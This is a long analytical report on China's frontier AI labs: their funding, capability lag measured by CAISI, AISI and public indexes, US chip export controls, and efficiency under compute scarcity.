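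Zhipu took much of GLM-5's design from methods other labs had published. The model uses DeepSeek's latent attention and sparse attention, and Zhipu trained it with a version of Muon, the optimizer Moonshot used for K2. Zhipu says sparse attention halved the cost of running the model.

Zhipu put more of its own work into reinforcement learning. When a model trains on long software tasks, some attempts finish much sooner than others, and chips that wait for the slowest attempt stand idle. Zhipu's system, called Slime, uses some chips to keep producing attempts while others train the model on the finished ones. An attempt may then come from a slightly older version of the model, so the software compares how likely the old and current versions are to write each token and ignores tokens for which the probabilities differ too much. Zhipu trained the model this way on more than 10,000 software engineering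 environments.

Despite this progress, Zhipu's Tang Jie worried in early 2026 that the gap with American labs might be "actually widening", according to Epoch AI. He reasoned that American labs keep much of their work closed, which makes it harder to see than China's open models.

The accounts give his worry some support. Zhipu's research spending grew by 45% in 2025 and MiniMax's by 34%. Even if we assume that a dollar bought 40% more computing than the year before, Zhipu's research computing would only have doubled, while training compute at the frontier was growing about fivefold a year. In the first half of 2026, after the listings, MiniMax spent 139% more on research than a year earlier, but Zhipu spent only 34% more.

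### A weak market for venture capital

Chinese start-ups had to raise money in a poor market. By Stanford HAI's yearly counts, private investment in Chinese AI fell from $13.4 billion in 2022 to $7.8 billion in 2023, and in 2025 it was still below its 2022 level. American investment grew sixfold between 2022 and 2025.

Investors had several reasons to stay away. The Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies, which began in late 2020, had cost shareholders a lot of money. From 2023, regulators made it harder for companies to list on mainland exchanges, one of the main ways venture investors get their money out. American funds had paid for much of China's earlier internet boom, but many withdrew as relations between the countries worsened. In January 2025 the US government began to restrict new American investment in Chinese AI.

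The investors who remained wanted the right to get their money back. At the end of 2025, Zhipu's accounts showed a debt of 10.1 billion yuan, more than four times its cash, for shares that carried this right. The debt disappeared when the company listed, because the investors gave up the right and became ordinary shareholders. A column on Stockopedia says that US–China tensions had hurt venture funding and that Zhipu and MiniMax were turning to the stock market unusually early. Listing brought both companies new money and removed the risk that earlier investors would ask for theirs back.

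Funding for Chinese AI start-ups recovered in 2026. Lee reports that they raised more than 110 billion yuan in the first quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. By then, two of the best-funded start-ups had stopped competing.

### Four of the six start-ups carried on

The six start-ups that attracted the most money and attention in 2023 and 2024 were Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. The Chinese press called them the AI tigers.

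Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023. Investors valued it at $1 billion within eight months, and it reportedly raised several hundred million dollars more in 2024. That October it released Yi-Lightning, which ranked in the top ten in Chatbot Arena's blind comparisons. Lee said the model cost about $3 million to train.

Three months later he announced that 01.AI would stop pursuing the largest models. Much of its pretraining team, which handled the main stage of training, moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and by March 2025 the company was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. He said that only the largest companies could keep paying for ever bigger models, and that a start-up had to earn money. He announced the change before DeepSeek released R1, so R1's success can't have caused it. 01.AI could train a competitive model for $3 million but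 still concluded that it couldn't afford to continue, which fits what Zhipu's and MiniMax's accounts show about the cost of experiments.

Baichuan completed a funding round of 5 billion yuan (about $690 million) in July 2024. In April 2025 its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, told employees that the company had spread itself too thin and would concentrate on medicine. Baichuan built the medical model it released that August on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, so it was no longer paying to pretrain its own large model for this work.

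Baichuan reportedly still had about 3 billion yuan in early 2026. But at the rate Zhipu was spending in the first half of 2025, even the full 5 billion yuan would have lasted only 15 months. Baichuan could afford to be a medical AI company for years, but it would soon have needed new investors to stay near the frontier.

StepFun, whose founder Jiang Daxin came from Microsoft, continued to train large general models. It raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and released a new one, Step 3.5 Flash, the following month. Four of the six therefore still do this work, while two gave it up or sharply reduced it within about two years of starting.

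Estimating the cost of a frontier lab from Moonshot and Zhipu alone introduces survivorship bias: because both succeeded, success looks cheaper and more certain than it was. Starting from all six start-ups avoids much of this bias, because they were prominent before anyone knew which would last. If all six had received equal funding, investors would have paid for one and a half start-ups for each one that carried on. They would have paid for two for each one that came near the frontier, if only Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are counted as having done so.

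That correction is small compared with a funding gap of ten to one or more, so survivorship bias can't explain the Chinese record. The correction may still be too small, because the six were the most successful fundraisers among more than a hundred Chinese developers of language models. On the other hand, the list leaves out DeepSeek, which had no outside investors.

### Companies with profits moved in

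While 01.AI and Baichuan withdrew, companies with large existing businesses began releasing big models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-Flash, with 560 billion parameters, in September 2025, and the phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion, that December. Scarce venture capital may therefore have had more effect on which companies compete than on whether any do.

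This view has considerable merit. The two newcomers replaced the two companies that left, at least in number, and some of the departing expertise remained in frontier development when 01.AI's researchers moved to Alibaba. Tencent fits less well because it launched its Hunyuan model in 2023, before either start-up withdrew, but it did not need venture investors either.

The newcomers also had an easier start than the six. By 2025 they could read DeepSeek's detailed reports and study its models, so their entry shows that a company with profits can join once others have worked out the methods. Profits also don't guarantee steady funding, since by late 2025 Meituan was losing money because of the same food-delivery price war that had hurt Alibaba.

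Replacing a start-up with a large company may also change the quality of the competition. If Moonshot and Zhipu had also lost their investors, China would still have had DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but not the two companies whose open-weight models were its strongest in the summer of 2026.

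## How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of the Chinese labs' lag range from about six weeks to ten months. Estimates for DeepSeek's V4 Pro alone range from two to eight months. The short estimates are harder to explain, because a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute should trail by about ten months.

### From test scores to months

The eight-month estimate for V4 Pro comes from CAISI (2026), the US government body that also tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Its method is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A pupil's marks depend both on the pupil's ability and on how hard the questions are, and the theory offers a way to estimate the two together. CAISI treats models as pupils and test tasks as questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

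p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so it has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. Its odds of success, p / (1 − p), come to e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels δ, which means that a stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 200 points triple the odds. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1260. The difference is 460 points:

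3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 to 14 times V4's. The higher figure uses the scale described in CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2, in which every 400 points is a tenfold increase in the odds.

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4 solves 10% of the time, it would succeed about 59% of the time. But if V4 succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can add less than five points, so the gap looks small on tests full of easy tasks. On three sets of school competition mathematics, for example, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

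CAISI estimates a model's lag by looking at when American models reached the same ability score. V4 did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own tests showed V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. DeepSeek's engineers had estimated a longer lag of three to six months.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. That gap is shorter than V4's eight months, but the improvement is less certain than it looks because CAISI had changed some of its tests. V4's results include ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, while GLM-5.2's results include no test of abstract reasoning. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4.

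### Hacking tests

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general reputation suggested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which covers 41 security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

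The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved it in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 still made partial progress, scoring 32% overall compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that any of the models could break into a well-protected company.

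The gap suggested by the score of zero out of 41 probably wasn't permanent. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. That test used a different browser and set-up, but the task was similar, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 only a month after K3.

The gap in cybersecurity, measured in months, looks much like the gap elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older. On the simulated network, which requires long planning, it matched one almost seven months older. AISI warned that this record did not show whether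 open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Zhipu was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. In October, Epoch AI placed the model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this estimate doesn't show that the gap had widened again, but it doesn't suggest further narrowing either.

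### Smaller gaps on popular indexes

Stanford HAI's 2026 index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Scientific American reported from an earlier edition that the gap on a test of general knowledge was nearly 20 percentage points in 2023. These percentages show that Chinese models improved a great deal, but converting them into months behind would require knowing how quickly scores were rising.

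Kimi K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index made the gap look smaller still. Taboga describes K3's score as comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculates a lag of about a month and a half on this index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggests that K3 cut a gap of six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

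On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used Artificial Analysis scores to put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) had extended a trend line to project that the gap would close that day, but warned that the trend came from a single benchmark.

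The table compares these estimates in months. For broad tests, the first two figures are CAISI's and the third is scaling01's calculation from Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The first two Artificial Analysis figures come from yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Model | Broad tests | Artificial Analysis index | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 2.2 | 5 on short tasks, over 7 on the simulated network |
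| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 3.4 | 4 on short tasks, nearly 7 on the simulated network |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | about 3 | – |

### Why the estimates differ

#### Public and held-out tests

Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, so they may end up in a model's training data. A developer can also train a model on similar tasks until its score rises. Neither happens easily with a held-out test, whose questions the tester keeps private.

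*How far behind are open models* (2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually 5 points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. For the latest models, the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made little difference.

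Part of the extra gap may be measurement error. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty set-up by the host can lower the scores. Hosting errors can't explain CAISI's result for V4, because CAISI ran the model on chips it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own scores.

#### Narrow and broad suites

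By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese labs have concentrated on this kind of work, which is also what many customers pay for. But K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath's difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range and, like CAISI's method, adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark. This is one reason K3's lag is three times as long on Epoch AI's index as on the Artificial Analysis index.

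Earlier models were uneven too. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics, against 92% for GPT-5, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking test where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may cause such uneven skills.

Even a suite of tests designed around practical work can mislead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) combined four tests of agentic work, and K3 beat Fable 5 on the combined result. Cloutier, Kan and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

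#### Matching one model with another

Frontier models come out every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Moonshot's K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. By this measure, K2.6 was between five and eight months behind.

Even the average lag is uncertain. Epoch AI reported in May that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. But it also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. Either the frontier had sped up or the four-month estimate is somewhat too short.

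#### Release dates and unreleased models

Lag is usually measured between release dates, which leaves out the time a lab has a model before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations had access from April. The public could use Fable 5, a slightly weaker related model, from June. If K3 had equalled Fable 5, it would have been 37 days behind by release date, but almost five months behind if measured from the day Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview.

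Moonshot also needed time between finishing K3 and releasing it, so only the difference between the two labs' delays should count toward the gap. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month to the true gap. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new, which makes them a poor explanation for a gap that has recently shrunk.

Some American models never reach the public. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Counting those models would lengthen the lag, perhaps by a lot, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much.

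### The dispute over CAISI's tests

Critics object that CAISI, an American agency, found some of the largest gaps on tests it built itself, PortBench and the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond. Outsiders can't run PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI's results. V4's score on the hacking test is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks.

CAISI replies that it fixed the suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This rules out picking tests because V4 did badly on them. The reply doesn't completely answer the objection, because CAISI had tested earlier DeepSeek models and could have known which kinds of task they did poorly on.

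Independent evidence gives more reason to trust CAISI's results. V4 was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation rather than the government. Private tests run by other groups put the gap at eight to ten months, at least as long as CAISI's estimate. CAISI is also unlikely to have been trying to make Chinese models look bad, because it used Zhipu's recommended prompt when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems. The model would have scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

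A better objection is to what CAISI chose to measure. Cybersecurity makes up a fifth of V4's overall score, although most users never need a model for hacking. V4 scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old.

CAISI also gave all models the same token budgets on agentic tasks, although V4's tokens are very cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4, so a user could try V4 about 70 times for the same money. More attempts would help on tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as hacking. So while eight months is a credible estimate of V4's lag in general ability, the lag in what a user can get done on a fixed budget may be shorter.

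### Roughly steady since early 2025

Chinese models were further behind in 2023 and early 2024 than they have been since. Epoch AI calculates an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months.

The case that the lag is still shrinking rests mainly on public tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from almost 10 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models caught up with the first closed model of each era about twice as fast as in the era before. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the first model of the agentic era. However, the trend covers only three eras, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models by the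 time an open-weight model matched Opus 4.5.

On held-out tests, however, *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and had grown by the spring of 2026. The analysis predates K3, which may have narrowed the gap again. On Epoch AI's index, the average lag of open-weight models was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Together, the broad and held-out tests suggest that the lag has been roughly steady since early 2025, most likely between four and eight months. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to a steady gap in compute. K3 was probably closer to four months behind, and V4 closer to eight.

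Even a steady lag can make a large difference in practice. By scaling01's figure, the time horizon of frontier models doubles about every four months, so models six months behind can handle software tasks only about a third as long.

V4 still refutes the entry claim if eight months behind counts as near the frontier. An eight-month lag is also easier to explain than the shorter one DeepSeek estimated. The rough estimate of V4's compute implied a lag of about 15 months, so other factors need to account for a difference of about seven months rather than nine to twelve.

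No Chinese lab has yet taken the lead, which would test the leadership claim. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 was American, and in 2026 K3 came first only on individual tests. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. A Chinese lab would have to improve faster than the frontier for some time to take the lead, and a steady lag is no evidence that this is happening. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its release. A shortage of chips could explain this record as well as a shortage of money.

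The lag could also shrink if a fall in investment slowed the American labs while Chinese labs continued at the same pace. Overall progress would then be slower.

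## Chip export controls: whether money or hardware is the limit

A lab's usable compute is the smaller of what it can pay for and what it can obtain:

usable chips = min(budget / price per chip, chips on offer)

Suppose a lab rents chips at $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year each. With $350 million, it can rent about 20,000 chips for a year. If suppliers have 50,000 available, doubling the budget doubles the lab's compute. If they have only 20,000, the extra $350 million adds no compute. An outsider who saw only slow progress couldn't tell whether the lab lacked money or chips.

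Most Chinese labs are somewhere between these two cases. With more money, a lab can outbid other customers for chips, rent them abroad or buy weaker Chinese ones. But each extra dollar buys less computing than it would for an American rival.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022. Its limits depended on a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections. BIS restricted those too in October 2023, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but very fast memory, so it is weak for training models but good for answering users.

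ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips Nvidia sold legally in each period. It compares different types of chip by converting each into the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed.

| Period | Chip | Estimated sales to China | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
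| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Some of China's chip shortage is its own choice. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. That summer it agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it because the government wants domestic chip makers to have customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the Chinese government also blocks imports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government bars from sale to China anyway. Enforcement seems loose, since the article calls it an open secret that many Chinese companies own or use such chips.

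BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026. Until then, it refused applications to export the chip to China by default. It now reviews them case by case, provided the exporter certifies that US supply is sufficient and has the chips tested in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the chips are subject to a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. It is unclear how many reached China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before reportedly moving production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

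All these rules covered shipping chips. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese lab could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. It generally had to rent them from a foreign company, because since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send such chips even to Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

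A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

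performance of one H100 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

threshold ≈ 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The rule counts linked data centres together. A lab could still run small experiments abroad without its supplier needing a licence under this provision, but DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, and Moonshot has 20,000 from Alibaba. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies.

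### Where the chips come from

ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute available to Chinese companies adds up four sources:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
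| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

In a companion analysis, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared their results only after finishing, but both had to guess a good deal. Smuggling is especially uncertain: Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents through 2025, almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's figure.

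The November rule targets the largest source. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use remote chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too pessimistic, because engineers can use a training cluster from another continent as long as its chips are close to each other.

#### Huawei and the cost of domestic chips

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in the table. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would then have 11 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined advantage of about a hundredfold.

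Chinese chips are also further behind in training than in answering users. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that replacing one Blackwell GB300 takes three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips for answering users and eight to ten for training. Software adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

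Even so, the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham calculates that the main training used about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and would have taken about 33 days. He finds Meituan's account technically plausible, although nobody outside the company can verify it. LongCat performs well below the frontier, but a company with enough money can apparently do a large training run without Nvidia chips.

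Training a bigger model on Chinese chips would be harder. By Cunningham's estimate, a run the size of Kimi K3's would take 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory finish it in five. A lab also needs access to chips for many months of experiments. Chinese chips were reportedly on several months' back order in mid-2026, so a start-up with the money to buy 50,000 might still have had to wait.

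### The dispute over Moonshot's Blackwell chips

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". Buying the servers would have broken US rules, but renting chips in Thailand was generally legal at the time.

Press reports citing unnamed sources support part of what he said. According to The Next Web, a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that it had access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia but did not specify whether it rented or bought them. Tom's Hardware summarises a report by The Information that Moonshot used Blackwells belonging to two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough to train K3, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-chip servers across several data centres. If the chips were in China, someone probably broke US rules to get them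 there, though not necessarily Moonshot.

Moonshot therefore probably used Blackwell chips. The reports don't establish whether it bought any, how many it used or how much of K3's training ran on them. The Commerce Department was investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips more generally.

If much of K3's training ran on the Blackwells, estimates based on the Alibaba cluster understate its training compute, and better methods explain less of the model's performance. It would also mean that the controls had made chips harder to get but not unobtainable, so a lab with more money could have got more of them.

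### How scarce compute has been

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. That ratio of about seven to one is close to the 7.5 to one ratio between American and Chinese large technology companies' capital spending in 2025. If chips had been much harder for Chinese companies to get than money, China's share of the compute should have been noticeably smaller than its share of the spending.

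This is weak evidence that money was as much of a limit as hardware. The compute ratio covers several years, while the spending ratio covers only one. More importantly, companies that can't get chips don't spend the money. If Alibaba cuts its investment plan because chip supply is uncertain, for example, the chip shortage will look like a lack of money.

The gap is so large that single US companies have computing power comparable to China's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents in 2025, about 60% of ChinaTalk's total for every company and institution in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns around 5 million, though Google uses many of them to serve its own users and cloud customers.

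Moonshot's 20,000 chips from Alibaba were less than 1% of the compute available to China, so the national shortage doesn't explain why it had so few. Much of the rest was unsuitable for training a large model because it consisted of H20s or was scattered in small groups. Other companies were using most of what was suitable, but with more money Moonshot could have outbid some of them.

Money can be the limit for one lab while chips are the limit for the country. If one start-up raises a billion dollars, it can outbid its Chinese competitors for chips and overtake them. If all the start-ups raise a billion dollars, they will mostly bid up the price of the same chips, although they can add to the supply by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or ordering them from Huawei. So when a Chinese lab speeds up after a funding round, that does not prove that more money would speed up Chinese AI as a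 whole.

The chip limit may soon become much tighter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the compute installed in the United States will be six times what is available to Chinese firms in 2027. If the US government cracked down on remote use and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the ratio would rise to 12. If effective compute at the frontier keeps growing 17-fold a year, doubling the gap would add

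log 2 / log 17 ≈ 0.24 years

or about three months, to the Chinese labs' lag. By 2030, Rhodium Group expects the ratio under such a policy to be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China can make. If the United States instead let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to between 3 and 5.

### Whether scarcity made the labs more efficient

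Chinese labs have published many ways to save compute, and Luong attributes this partly to necessity. The clearest example is DeepSeek's software to work around the H800's slow connections. Meituan had to divide LongCat's training in six ways across weaker chips with little memory. Meituan says the way it arranged and connected the chips raised training speed by about 30%.

Epoch AI suggests that scarcity could also help by letting labs take chances on untested designs, because they lose less when a small training run fails. A lab whose runs cost many times more has a reason to keep to methods it knows.

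On 23 November 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. At the time, GLM-5.5, which is meant to have about 3 trillion parameters, was behind schedule.

Scarcity clearly influenced what these researchers worked on, but it may not have left their labs better off. A lab with a tenth of its rivals' chips has to be ten times as efficient to match them, and the measured advantages are far smaller. DeepSeek-V3 cost perhaps half of what the industry trend predicted, and Moonshot's reported 2.5-fold efficiency gain between K2 and K3 was smaller than estimates of the yearly gain for the field as a whole.

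A shortage of chips also makes it harder to find better methods, because it limits a lab's experiments and some methods work best at large scale. The Transformer, for example, saves a larger share of compute as training runs grow, so a lab that can run only small tests may underrate such a method. Epoch AI notes that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

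The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that chip shortages slow the labs. People familiar with Moonshot said it expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. The six-month figure matches the gaps between K2, K2.5 and K3. If compute alone determined the interval, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute was abroad. That is plausible given ChinaTalk's estimate of over a third for China as a whole.

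This forecast comes from unnamed people and concerns a complete cut-off that had not yet happened. A company facing new restrictions also has reasons to stress the damage, such as getting priority for domestic chips. But the forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity helps. If having fewer chips made Moonshot's researchers inventive enough to make up for the shortage, Moonshot should not expect to take twice as long.

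The Business Times also reports that the new rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, so chips are only part of the reason for the delay.

Scarcity seems to have slowed Chinese labs overall while directing their research towards saving compute. Cunningham similarly concludes that the controls raise costs and slow developers down, but increasingly affect how they build models more than whether they can build them.

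### Which limit applied to which lab

According to Liang, chips were DeepSeek's limit in 2024. They also seem to have been the main limit for Alibaba in 2026, when it had large cash reserves but an uncertain chip supply.

01.AI and Baichuan gave up the race for the largest models mainly for financial reasons, judging by their founders' explanations and their funding. Before its listing, MiniMax was probably also limited more by money than by hardware, because it depended on investors to pay for its compute. Zhipu's case is less clear. It was short of cash in 2025, but the US government had also put it on the Entity List that January, so suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled American technology.

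The start-ups' difficulties from 2023 to 2025 are therefore useful evidence about capital, even though export controls were in force throughout. That DeepSeek and Alibaba did not take the lead is much weaker evidence, because extra money would not have bought either of them an American lab's supply of chips. This limit on chips makes it, if anything, more impressive that they came near the frontier.

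## How much the Chinese labs relied on better-funded rivals' work

The Chinese labs' record is less impressive if richer companies paid for much of the work behind it. Generic drugs are cheap because another company has already paid for the research and clinical trials, so their price doesn't show that new drugs can be developed with little money. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have spent little for the same reason. Their success would then show that a lab can follow the frontier on a small budget, but not that the frontier would have moved as fast without investors.

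### When a method narrows the gap

For each of the three routes that Epoch AI considers (inventing better methods, copying rivals' methods and distilling their models), what matters is how much more it helps the poorer lab than the richer one:

remaining gap = gap in compute × (richer lab's gain / poorer lab's gain)

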